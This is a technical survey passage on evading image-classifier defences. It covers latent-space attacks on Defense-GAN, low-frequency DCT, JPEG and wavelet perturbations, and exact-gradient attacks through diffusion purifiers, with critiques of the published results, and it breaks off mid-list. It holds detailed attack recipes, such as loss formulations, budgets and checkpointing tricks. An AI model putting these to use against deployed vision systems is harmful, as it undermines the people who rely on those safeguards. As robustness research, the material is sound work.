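*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator G on clean images and classifies an input x as follows.

1. Draw R random latent codes.
2. From each code, take L steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated picture and the input.
3. Keep the code z* whose picture is closest to x.
4. Classify G(z*) instead of x.

The classifier therefore receives only images from the generator's range, which is the set of all images it can produce. Papers on this subject often call this set the generator's manifold. Samangouei and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained generator would reproduce clean images almost exactly, so the projection should do them little harm. They hypothesize that the projection also removes adversarial noise. This hypothesis would fail if the generator could produce images that look like one digit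 but that the classifier labels as another.

They also expected the descent loop to make white-box attacks difficult. One step of the loop is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖²

Let Dₜ be the matrix of derivatives of zₜ with respect to the input pixels. Differentiating the step gives

Dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) Dₜ + 2η Jₜᵀ

where Jₜ is the generator's Jacobian and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to z. Each new step multiplies everything inherited from earlier steps by I − ηHₜ. In directions where the distance curves upwards, and with a suitably small step size, early contributions fade, which is harmless once the loop has converged. In directions where it curves downwards, they grow. A factor of 1.05 per step becomes about 17,000 after 200 steps. Step 3 adds jumps, because a tiny change in x can make a different restart the winner, and the derivative gives no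 sign of this.

Samangouei and colleagues attacked their own defence by unrolling the loop. Athalye and colleagues point out that this attack fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%, although the perturbations could be any size. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with an 8, so a working attack should succeed every time, and the low success rates are evidence of a broken gradient.

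### Choosing a map that the defence leaves alone

The attacker chooses h so that g(h(z)) = h(z), which removes the purifier g and its loop from the gradient calculation. The gradient with respect to z is then J_hᵀ ∇f, where J_h is the Jacobian of h and ∇f is the classifier's gradient at h(z). This gradient is exact wherever the condition holds, whereas BPDA's is an approximation. If g projects perfectly onto the range of a generator G, the obvious choice is h = G, because G(z) is already in that range and g leaves it unchanged.

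A latent search considers only images the generator can produce, so it may miss some adversarial examples if its distance limit is too small. Suppose the original x lies at ℓ2 distance η from the generator's range, and some x' within ε of x fools the defence. The classifier then gets the projection of x' wrong. This projection is at most η + ε from x', so by the triangle inequality it is at most η + 2ε from x. A latent search with a limit of η + 2ε could therefore find a counterpart to every adversarial example of the defence. A search limited to ε may miss some, and if η is larger than ε, it has no valid images to choose from.

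PixelDefend has no equally obvious h. It leaves a picture unchanged only if every value is already the most probable one in its own window, and even its own outputs can fail this test. Suppose a value starts at 100 and the PixelCNN assigns steadily higher probability to values closer to 130. The first pass moves the value to 116, the edge of its window, and a second pass moves it to 130. Song and colleagues also describe an adaptive variant meant to leave sufficiently probable images alone, which would leave many more pictures unchanged, but the attacker would still need a differentiable way to find them near x.

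### Adversarial pictures that the real projector undoes

Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, because Defense-GAN was not accurate on CIFAR-10. They solved

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier errs and c sets its weight. They started from the latent code that best reproduces x and ran 50,000 gradient steps per image, in under a minute each. The search always succeeded, since it only has to differentiate through the generator once. Fooling the unprotected classifier took a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.45, and fooling it with a picture from the generator took about 2.1. So the generator can draw adversarial examples, and they aren't much further away than ordinary ones.

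A perfect projector would return the images found by a latent-space search unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify them. Defense-GAN usually alters them because its gradient descent ends at a different latent code from the one the search found.

A small error in the defence's projection can undo the attack. As a toy example, suppose the generator's pictures lie along a straight line, z is the position on the line, and the classifier errs when z exceeds 1.9. The attacker submits the picture at z = 2, and the defence's projection loop starts at z = −1. If each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, 13.4% of the starting distance is left after 200 steps. The loop then stops at 2 − 0.134 × 3 = 1.60, and the classifier labels that picture correctly. For the loop to stop above 1.9, the attacker has to submit a picture at about z = 2.35.

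An attack that minimises distance is badly placed for this, since it stops just past the decision boundary.

Athalye and colleagues then fell back on BPDA, using the identity in place of the projection in the backward pass and penalising ℓ2 distance. This reduced accuracy to 55% with a maximum distortion of 0.0051. They divide distances by the number of pixels, 784, so the limit is 4.0 in ordinary ℓ2 distance, nearly three times the distance needed to fool the unprotected classifier. Changing sixteen pixels from black to white gives the same distance. The attack broke the defence only partly, and Carlini posed breaking it fully as an open challenge in a conference talk.

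### Allowing for the projector's errors

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, took up the challenge. They kept the latent search but required the classifier to err on noisy copies of the picture as well:

maximise over z: E[ m( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖ ) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here m is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, τ is random Gaussian noise, and σ sets the noise's length. At each step the attack averages over 100 draws of τ, as EOT does. Defense-GAN tends to recover a code close but not identical to the attacker's, so the attacker wants an image whose neighbours are also misclassified. The search starts from the latent code that best reproduces x, enforces the distance limit with a penalty whose weight adapts as it runs, and keeps the best of several restarts.

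With σ = 0.5, the attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3%. This test used the settings of Athalye and colleagues, under which the loop takes 20,000 steps from each of 20 starting points. The original settings, 200 steps from each of 10 starting points, make the reconstructions vary more from run to run. Against the original settings, Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ between 1 and 3.5 on each image and reduced accuracy to 5%.

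| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | How it handles the projection loop | ℓ2 distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samangouei and colleagues | Differentiates through the unrolled loop | No limit | Fools the models on under 5% to 30% of images |
| Athalye and colleagues, latent search | Assumes a perfect projector | About 2.1 on average | Always fools the classifier, but generally not the real defence |
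| Athalye and colleagues, BPDA | Runs the loop forwards, identity backwards | At most 4.0 | 55% accuracy |
| Jalal and colleagues, latent search with noise | Replaces the loop with random noise | At most 4.0 | 3% or 5% accuracy, depending on the defence's settings |

The need for some margin is easy to state. Let r be the distance between the attacker's picture h(z) and what the defence makes of it, and suppose that m changes by at most K per unit of distance in that region. Then

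m(g(h(z))) ≥ m(h(z)) − K·r

and the attack is certain to succeed if m(h(z)) is greater than K·r. Averaging over noise is one way to get this margin. It is a crude model of the projector's error, though, which always lies within the generator's range and may point straight back towards the correct class. Noise in a random direction among 784 pixels typically changes m by about a twenty-eighth as much as an error of the same length pointing in the worst direction. This may be why the less accurate loop called for such large values of σ.

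It's hard to tell how much of the improvement over BPDA came from the latent variables. Jalal and colleagues used the same distance limit as Athalye and colleagues, but they also added the noise and spent the available distance on a larger margin, whereas the earlier latent search kept the distance as small as possible. The missing comparison is a latent search with the full limit and no noise. (They also describe 0.0051 as the average distortion of the BPDA attack, while Athalye and colleagues call it the maximum. If it was the average, BPDA had the looser budget and the comparison favours the latent search even more.)

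The attack's ℓ2 limit of 4.0 is also large. When Jalal and colleagues tested a defence of their own, they used limits of 1.5 and 2.5, and an adversarially trained MNIST classifier had already dropped to 76% accuracy at 2.5. The 3% result therefore shows that Defense-GAN gives almost no protection at 4.0, but it is weaker evidence about smaller perturbations.

### Pairs of latent codes

The same paper describes a second search, which its authors call the overpowered attack. It looks for two latent codes whose pictures are close together but which the classifier labels differently:

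maximise over z and z': L( C(G(z)), C(G(z')) ), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z')‖ ≤ 2η + ε

C is the classifier, L measures how far its two outputs differ, and η is now a rejection threshold. The target is a simplified version of Defense-GAN that projects each input and refuses to classify it if the projection is η or more away. If the defence accepts both an original x and an attacked x' within ε of it, each lies within η of its projection, so the two projections are at most 2η + ε apart. The largest loss over all pairs within that distance is therefore an upper bound on the damage any attack can do, however badly the projection works. A gradient search may miss that maximum, so failing to find a damaging pair doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

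Neither image in the pair has to resemble a real photograph. A pair can show that the classifier is inconsistent without giving the attacker an adversarial version of any particular image, so Jalal and colleagues had to fix x to attack Defense-GAN.

The paper tests the pair search on a classifier that predicts gender in the CelebA set of celebrity portraits. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs were within a distance limit looser than the one used in the search, and the classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of those pairs. The paper reports 0% accuracy for the projection defence under this attack. It also says that none of the images changed the label when passed through the complete defence, because the projection was imperfect. The 0% presumably describes an ideal projector, and it isn't a measurement of the working system.

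The paper's proposed defence, the Robust Manifold Defense, puts the pair search inside adversarial training. On MNIST, it starts with a classifier trained against PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Each cycle finds 50 pairs, takes one small gradient step to bring the classifier's outputs on each pair closer together, and then runs five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. The cycle is repeated about ten times. Because the classifier has already learned to handle the training set, the generator is meant to supply difficult images beyond it. Using too many pairs harms the classifier, because it fits the generator's artefacts.

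| ℓ2 budget, PGD with 40 steps | Adversarial training | TRADES, a variant of it | With latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

These results are suspect. All three classifiers were trained at a budget of 1.5, but raising the budget to 2.5 lowers the accuracy of the one trained with latent pairs by only one point, compared with 14 and 22 points for the other two. Either training on the pairs made it robust far beyond its training budget, or PGD stopped finding the adversarial examples that exist. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 lowered its accuracy by at most 0.05 points, but this doesn't settle the question, because a masked gradient can make a long attack fail as well as a short one. The MNIST tests used no attack other than PGD, so they can't support a claim of state-of-the-art robustness.

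### A map that a network could not learn

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, built a defence that the reparameterisation appears to fail against. Their transformation g is itself an adversarial attack. It adds random noise to the input, then runs 13 steps of PGD against a small separate network, pushing the image towards the class to which that network assigns the lowest probability. g can change each pixel value by up to 0.2, more than six times the attacker's budget of 0.031. They train the main classifier on the transformed images, and it reaches 82.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

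The large changes are meant to defeat BPDA. When the separate network was untrained, the average transformed image stayed close to the input, and BPDA, using the identity function as its substitute, reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Adversarially training that network moved the average transformed image much further from the input and kept accuracy above 80% under the same attack.

For the reparameterisation, Xiao and Zheng argue that a suitable h would have to produce adversarial examples for the separate network directly, without any search, and that such a function is very unlikely to exist. They tried anyway, by training a convolutional network to imitate g:

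minimise over θ: E ‖h(x + δ; θ) − g_δ(x)‖²

where δ is the random starting noise. The network fitted its training images but had a high error on new ones. Attacking through it left the defended model with 81.1% accuracy, within two points of its clean accuracy. BPDA did slightly better, at 80.2%.

This experiment doesn't test the construction of Athalye and colleagues. A network h that imitates g, so that h(x) ≈ g(x), is a learned substitute for g of the kind BPDA uses. The construction needs an h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), but this g changes its own outputs. Once g has pushed an image to the class that the separate network found least likely, that class is the most likely, so a second pass pushes the image towards some other class. Even a perfect imitation of g would produce images as much as 0.2 from the original, far outside the attacker's budget.

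This makes the reparameterisation unsuitable here, but it doesn't make the defence robust. The most successful attack in the paper was a black-box attack that transferred adversarial examples from an independently trained network and left 78.1% accuracy. White-box attackers can do everything that black-box attackers can, so Athalye and colleagues take weaker white-box results as a sign of gradient masking. The gap is only two points, but the white-box attacks barely affected the model. A brief search turned up no later re-evaluation of this defence, so the reported 78.1% robust accuracy rests on the original tests.

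### What the attacker needs

These cases imply four conditions for a latent attack on a projection defence, and the attacker can check most of them before running a long search.

1. The real defence returns the map's pictures almost unchanged. The attacker can draw some random codes, run the complete defence on h(z), and measure how far each picture moves. Diffusion purifiers add fresh noise to every input, so they can satisfy this only approximately.
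2. The map can draw misclassified pictures within the budget. A quick check is to fit the latent code to each clean image. If the best reconstruction is already further away than ε, the attack cannot succeed on that image.
3. The picture lies far enough past the decision boundary to survive the projector's error. The movement measured under the first condition indicates how much margin the search needs.
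4. The final picture fools the complete defence, starting from an original test image. For a random defence, the attacker should repeat this check with fresh random draws, especially after trying several noise levels and keeping whichever worked.

The second condition may be the hardest to meet on natural photographs. The successful attacks on Defense-GAN all used 28 × 28 greyscale digits, which a small generator can reproduce well. On CIFAR-10, the defence was too inaccurate to be worth attacking.

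## Why do low-frequency perturbations get past defences tuned to pixel noise?

Unlike the latent attacks on Defense-GAN, frequency attacks can be applied to any photograph, because every image is a sum of waves. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it rises and falls across the picture. A sky that shades from pale to dark blue consists mostly of low frequencies, while grass, fabric and camera noise contain many high ones.

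### The cosine transform and frequency masks

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of pixels as the strengths of an equal number of cosine patterns. For four pixels, the patterns are roughly:

- c₀ = (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50)
- c₁ = (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65)
- c₂ = (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50)
- c₃ = (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27)

Multiplying the row by a pattern pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives the pattern's strength, called its coefficient. The perturbation (8, 8, −8, 8), which changes every pixel by eight levels, has coefficients of about (8, 4.3, 8, −10.5). Multiplying each of the four patterns by its coefficient and adding them together gives back the exact perturbation.

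Now set the last two coefficients to zero and transform back. The result is (6.8, 5.2, 2.8, 1.2), a smooth ramp. This operation is a frequency mask:

FreqMask(δ) = IDCT( m ⊙ DCT(δ) )

IDCT is the inverse transform, and m has a 1 for each coefficient the attacker keeps and a 0 for each one dropped. For a whole picture, each pattern is a horizontal cosine multiplied by a vertical one, and the attacker transforms each colour channel separately.

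The attacker searches over δ but gives the classifier x + FreqMask(δ). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is the pixel gradient passed through the same mask. A sign step then brings the fine patterns back into δ, so the attacker has to mask the finished perturbation as well. Masking can also push the perturbation over its budget. The same mask turns (8, 8, −8, −8) into (9.7, 4, −4, −9.7), so the attacker has to check the pixel values again.

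### Masks of equal size

By 2018 several attacks had benefited from restricting perturbations to low frequencies. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), for instance, did this to reduce the number of queries in black-box attacks. But dropping the high frequencies also makes the search space smaller, and that alone might have explained the gains. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) separated the effect of low frequencies from the effect of a smaller search space by comparing masks that keep the same number of coefficients in different parts of the spectrum.

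The ImageNet images were 299 × 299 pixels, so each colour channel had 89,401 frequency coefficients. Each mask kept about n × n of them, which is 73% for n = 256, 18% for n = 128, 4.6% for n = 64 and 1.1% for n = 32.

| Mask | Coefficients kept | Length of one wave, in the direction where it varies faster |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The lowest 128 in both directions | 4.7 pixels or more |
| Mid | A band from about the 191st to the 230th | 2.6 to 3.1 pixels |
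| High | Everything above about the 270th | 2 to 2.2 pixels |
| Random | Randomly chosen rows and columns, averaged over three draws | Mixed |

Sharma and colleagues used PGD with momentum and ran each attack on 1,000 images. Untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, had a budget of 16/255 and took one step or ten. Targeted attacks, which have to produce one chosen class out of 1,000, had a budget of 32/255 and took ten steps.

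They used NasNet as their undefended model and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet as their basic defended one. The top four defences in a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 had all placed a preprocessor in front of a group of classifiers that included this Inception-ResNet. Sharma and colleagues rebuilt each of them as the preprocessor plus that single network:

- D1, the winner, uses a trained denoiser. Its training loss compares the classifier's outputs on the clean image and on the denoised one.
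- D2 randomly resizes and pads the image. Athalye and colleagues had already broken this kind of preprocessing with EOT.
- D3 shears, shifts, zooms and rotates the image.
- D4 applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

In the white-box tests, the attacker computed the perturbation on the target network. In the grey-box tests, the attacker computed it on the adversarially trained network alone, then used it against that network with a preprocessor in front. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed it on other networks.

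### Success rates with and without the mask

The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting, so the smaller search space does not explain the gains. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same pattern of results as the low-frequency mask.

In the white-box tests on the adversarially trained network, the low-frequency mask helped one-step untargeted attacks and ten-step targeted attacks. It did not help ten-step untargeted attacks, because the pixel attack already succeeded consistently. On NasNet, the mask made the attack worse. Like any restricted map, the mask adds no new perturbations within the budget, so it can only help where the pixel attack searches badly or where the pixel attack's perturbations don't transfer to another model.

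The grey-box gains were large in every test. Low-frequency perturbations, even targeted ones, succeeded as often with the D1 denoiser as without it.

Each cell below gives the black-box success rate, in percent, of the ordinary attack, then of the low-frequency attack with n = 128. Both attacks are untargeted and use ten steps.

| Networks used to compute the perturbation | NasNet (undefended) | Adversarially trained | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
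|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended | 30 → 27 | 9 → 18 | 7.3 → 18 | 9 → 18 | 11 → 21 | 12 → 16 |
| Three undefended | 70 → 65 | 18 → 46 | 21 → 48 | 20 → 43 | 20 → 46 | 24 → 43 |
| One adversarially trained | 7.9 → 39 | 7.8 → 37 | 4.1 → 36 | 6.1 → 34 | 8.6 → 37 | 8.4 → 35 |
| Three adversarially trained | 19 → 62 | 13 → 60 | 5.8 → 60 | 13 → 55 | 16 → 54 | 18 → 59 |

Averaged over the 20 pairs with a defended target, success rises from 13% to 39%. For targeted black-box attacks the mask didn't help.

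Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended models are roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The bottom two rows support this, but in the top two rows the defended models still do better. Perturbations computed on three undefended networks fool NasNet 65% of the time and the defended models 43% to 48% of the time. The conclusion therefore holds best when the attacker computes the perturbation on adversarially trained networks.

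The first column shows that the mask also helps against NasNet, which has no defence. When the perturbation comes from three adversarially trained networks, the mask raises the success rate from 19% to 62%. Part of the gain must therefore come from the source networks rather than from a gap in the target's defences. The ordinary attack on those networks finds perturbations that transfer poorly to any other model.

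Neither attack in the grey-box tests took the preprocessor into account, so the results compare two non-adaptive attacks. An attacker who used BPDA or EOT might not need the mask.

Sharma and colleagues add that people can see the low-frequency perturbations, though they can still tell what the picture shows. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, ordinary perturbations are imperceptible, but the masked ones are visible when n is 128 or less, which includes every masked attack in the table.

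### A smaller dataset, a different result

On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, and the low mask only weakened the attack. White-box success fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 coefficients to 46.4% with 16 × 16 and 26.5% with 4 × 4. (The network misclassifies 12.9% of clean images, and these figures presumably include them.)

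They attribute the difference to image size, since a 32-pixel image has too few frequencies for the restriction to matter. That may be right, but the training method changed too. Mądry and colleagues trained their network on PGD examples, while the ImageNet network was trained with ensemble adversarial training, so we can't tell from this experiment which change mattered.

### What a preprocessor removes

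According to a summary by RBC Borealis, the research institute where they worked, Sharma and colleagues did the study because attack algorithms almost always return high-frequency perturbations, so a defence designed against those may miss low-frequency ones.

A three-pixel median filter completely removes the perturbation (0, 8, 0, −8, 0) from a flat grey row, because each changed pixel has two unchanged neighbours. If the perturbation is instead the smooth ramp (2, 4, 6, 8, 10), the filter leaves the three inner pixels as they were, because each is already the median of itself and its two neighbours. A filter that removed the ramp would also remove ordinary shading, which the classifier needs. A trained denoiser has the same trade-off, and if its training examples contained only pixel noise, training did not push it to remove anything smoother. Low-frequency attacks on diffusion purifiers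 are based on the same idea.

It doesn't follow that the lowest frequencies are always best. Suppose the preprocessor multiplies the perturbation at frequency k by aₖ, and the classifier's loss rises by sₖ for each unit that gets through. A unit of perturbation at that frequency then raises the loss by aₖsₖ. For a fixed ℓ2 length, the best perturbation to first order has strengths proportional to this product. With invented numbers:

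| | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that the preprocessor lets through (a) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity of an ordinary classifier (s) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Product | 0.9 | **1.4** | 0.8 |
| Sensitivity of an adversarially trained classifier (s) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product | **0.9** | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Against the ordinary classifier, high-frequency perturbations work best without the preprocessor, and middle-frequency ones work best with it. Against the adversarially trained classifier, low-frequency perturbations work best with or without the preprocessor, which hardly weakens them.

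### Attacks on JPEG coefficients

JPEG compression is a preprocessor whose effect on different frequencies is known. It splits the image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, cuts each into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and takes the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of every block. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns get larger steps because people notice them less. Georgia Tech's *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* suggests that compression might also remove adversarial perturbations, since people can't see most of them.

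JPEG compression removes fine patterns more easily than coarse ones. If each pixel can change by at most 8 levels, a perturbation can change the coefficient of the finest pattern in a block by at most about 53, and only if all 64 pixels contribute. The standard brightness table at quality 50 has a step of 99 for this pattern, so if the coefficient was zero, any change below 49.5 rounds back to zero. For the coarsest pattern, the step is 16 and the perturbation can change the coefficient by up to 64. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which presents a method for protecting photographs against misuse by image generators, found that low-frequency coefficients kept about 80% to 90% of their size after compression, while at quality 50 the highest-frequency coefficients kept only 15% to 20%.

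Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, searched over JPEG coefficients directly. Sielmann and Stelldinger (2024) present the same attack in a conference paper. The attacker may change each coefficient by a fraction of its size, and a weight for each frequency limits that fraction. Sielmann compared weightings that favour low, medium or high frequencies, or treat all frequencies equally. He computed the perturbations on an undefended ResNet and tested them on three versions of another network, DenseNet. He considered an attack efficient if it fooled the network on many images for a given perceived change, which he measured with LPIPS and with CIEDE2000, a formula for visible colour difference.

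| Target | Most efficient on CIFAR-10 | Most efficient on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | High | Medium |
| JPEG at quality 50 before classification | Medium | Medium |
| Adversarially trained | Low under LPIPS, medium under CIEDE2000 | Little difference; low slightly ahead under CIEDE2000 |

In the first two rows for CIFAR-10, as in the invented example, adding compression moves the best frequencies for the attack from high to medium. On ImageNet, JPEG compression at quality 50 gave little protection against perturbations at low or medium frequencies.

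"Medium" here depends on how Sielmann measures change. In his tests with absolute limits, the best weighting allowed the largest changes at the lowest frequencies and smaller changes at higher frequencies. Low-frequency coefficients are usually large, so even a big change to one is a small fraction of its value. A change of 20 to a coefficient of 400 is 5%, while a change of 10 to a coefficient of 20 is 50%. Sielmann converted the best absolute weighting into fractions and got his medium weighting.

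The two studies also label frequencies differently. In an 8 × 8 block, mid-frequency patterns have waves about 4 to 8 pixels long. Most of these wavelengths fall inside the low mask of Sharma and colleagues at n = 128, which keeps waves down to 4.7 pixels, and all are longer than those their mid mask keeps. The two results therefore disagree less than their wording suggests. Both suggest that the finest patterns work less well once a preprocessor is in place, and neither shows that the very coarsest work best.

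### Attacks on wavelet subbands

A wavelet transform also separates coarse from fine detail, but it records where in the image the detail occurs. The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes each 2 × 2 square of pixels and computes half their sum and three differences. The sums form a half-sized, smoothed copy of the image called the LL subband. The differences form the LH, HL and HH subbands, which hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

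Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *WaveTransform*, attack chosen subbands:

1. Add random noise within the budget of 8/255 to the image.
2. Split the image into subbands.
3. Move every coefficient in the chosen subbands by 0.05 in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Transform back and clip to the budget.
5. Repeat for 20 steps, with up to 20 restarts.

Leaving subbands out of the search restricts the perturbation only loosely, because the starting noise covers all the subbands and clipping can put energy back into the omitted ones. With the usual scaling, one step on an LL coefficient moves four pixels by 0.025 each, which is most of the 0.031 budget, so clipping can begin at the second step.

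The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50, first without a defence and then with one that smooths the network's early layers.

| Subbands attacked | No defence | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38% | 91.92% |
| LL (coarse) | 3.11% | 2.42% |
| LH | 7.10% | 5.73% |
| HL | 6.56% | 5.03% |
| HH (finest) | 13.77% | 10.05% |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03% | 0.65% |
| All four | 0.16% | 0.11% |

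Pixel PGD reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0.06%, so the wavelet attack had no advantage there. With smoothing, accuracy under PGD rose by 30%, while the wavelet attack became slightly stronger. Anshumaan and colleagues present this as evidence of resilience, but low frequencies cannot be the reason. The attack on the high-frequency HH subband also grew stronger, although smoothing should have weakened it most. The paper also leaves unclear whether both attacks used the smoothed network's gradients. If only one did, that could explain the difference.

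The attack was much weaker against adversarially trained models. It left 60.81% accuracy on a ResNet-50 trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, and 62.73% on a WideResNet trained with TRADES. Plain PGD had left Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model with 46% accuracy at the same budget. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it gives no reason to prefer wavelets.

### Do the results hold for current models?

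Sharma and colleagues tested defences from 2017. Later adversarial training usually follows the method of Mądry and colleagues, which probably exposes the network to smoother perturbations as training goes on. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found that perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ImageNet model had more low-frequency energy than those computed on a standard one. If the pixel attack already produces coarse patterns, a low-frequency mask improves it less.

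*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined the spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations on ImageNet at 4/255 and found that a standard vision transformer relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) perturbed block-DCT coefficients in 1,000 ImageNet images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the rise in loss. Sensitivity fell unevenly from low to high frequencies in an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, an undefended ResNet-50 and an undefended vision transformer. Sensitivity to low frequencies on ImageNet is therefore not unique to defended models.

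High-frequency perturbations can still be harmful too. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to one frequency band at a time at 8/255 against models that process both images and text. The low-frequency attack succeeded on 79% of 400 samples, and the high-frequency attack was also effective. The frequency band a model relies on also doesn't determine how robust it is, according to the title of *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), a study of networks trained with guidance from brain data.

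Sharma and colleagues left open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently hard to achieve or whether adversarial training had included too few low-frequency examples. Sielmann's results support the second explanation. Ordinary adversarial training made low-frequency attacks on his CIFAR-10 network less successful, though it helped more at high frequencies. When he trained on a weighted mixture of JPEG attacks that covered different parts of the spectrum, the network became robust to attacks across the whole spectrum and to pixel attacks.

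The evidence about current models is indirect. A direct test would run white-box attacks with and without the mask on a recent PGD-trained ImageNet model, with enough steps for both to converge. The mask would probably help the attack little on such a model. It can help more against a preprocessor whose gradients the attacker cannot use.

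## Do low-frequency searches break diffusion-based purification?

Low-frequency attacks had their most striking success against diffusion purifiers. Using learned filters, Kassis and colleagues reduced the accuracy of ten purified classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to between 0% and 3.1%, even though each classifier took a majority vote over many purified copies of the image. Their paper also corrects the gradients used in earlier attacks and changes how evaluators count a successful attack. Each change affects measured accuracy on its own, so the filters account for only part of the drop from earlier published figures.

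### Adding noise and removing it

After mixing the input with noise up to time t*, a diffusion purifier such as DiffPure works back to time zero in small steps. Each step relies on a score model s, a network that estimates which small change would make a noisy image more probable. The purifier moves the image in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. With step length Δ and noise rate β(t), one step is

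x̂(t − Δ) = x̂(t) + ½β(t) · [x̂(t) + 2s(x̂(t), t)] · Δ + √(β(t)Δ) · noise

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses t* = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, so the image passes through the network 100 times. GDMP, another widely tested purifier, adds a term to each step that pulls the image back towards the input. It purifies each CIFAR-10 image four times in a row, with 36 steps each time.

An attacker who differentiates through this chain in the ordinary way has to store the network's activations from all 100 passes at once, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. A numerical error in one step also corrupts the gradient for every earlier step. Because the noise is fresh on each run, the attacker also has to average over many runs, as in EOT.

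Early evaluations therefore used approximations. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time instead of storing the activations, and measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* differentiated through a version of the purifier with fewer, longer steps, and measured 48.28%.

Later attacks used checkpointing, which in principle gives the exact gradient. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the 100 intermediate images. Working backwards from the classifier, the attacker recomputes one step, differentiates through it, discards its activations and moves to the previous step. If u is the gradient of the loss with respect to a step's output, the gradient with respect to its input x̂ is the gradient of ⟨step(x̂), u⟩ with u held fixed.

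DiffAttack adds a loss at intermediate steps, meant to push the purified image off course early. DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on the same purifiers, assumes that the attack can succeed on some draws of the noise while others give misleading gradients, and it concentrates on the vulnerable draws.

### Which perturbations survive

The usual explanation of purification, that the noise swamps the perturbation, holds for individual pixel values but not along the perturbation's own direction. Under the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.9 at t* = 0.1. On the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models use for pixel values, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 per value, about five times the largest change an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. But a perturbation that uses the full budget on all 3,072 values has a total length of about 3.3 after mixing, roughly ten times the noise's typical size of 0.32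 along that direction. This ratio is the same for coarse and fine patterns, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

The denoiser treats coarse and fine patterns differently. Suppose natural images varied along each frequency pattern independently, following a normal distribution with variance S. An ideal diffusion purifier would then multiply a small change along that pattern by

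αS / (αS + 1 − α)

With α = 0.9, this factor is 0.99 for a pattern with variance 10, 0.47 for variance 0.1 and 0.009 for variance 0.001. Natural images vary far more along coarse patterns than fine ones, so the purifier would keep coarse changes and remove fine ones. Real images don't follow normal distributions, and a real denoiser also preserves sharp edges, but the calculation still gives a reason to expect low-frequency perturbations to survive. Kassis and colleagues argue that the noise easily masks high-frequency changes, but that alone isn't enough reason to expect low-frequency ones to survive.

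The same factors, which are the purifier's derivatives, may also explain why BPDA does poorly here. BPDA with the identity replaces them all with 1, so the attacker uses much of the budget on fine patterns that the purifier removes. An exact gradient includes the factors, so it favours coarse patterns even when the attacker searches over pixels, although taking the gradient's sign restores some fine detail.

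Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, call BPDA's identity assumption ineffective for diffusion purifiers, but "weak" would be more accurate. In Kassis and colleagues' majority-vote tests on CIFAR-10, BPDA lowered GDMP's accuracy from 92.19% to 53.52%, while the exact gradient lowered it to 16.8%. For DiffPure, the exact gradient lowered accuracy 33 points further than BPDA did.

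### Correcting the gradients

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues found several ways in which earlier attacks fell short:

- A popular library stores the diffusion time in a different number format from the one used in ordinary checkpointing code. The rounding differs, so the score model runs at slightly different times in the two passes. On a single test image, this made the error as large as the correct gradient at t* = 0.1.
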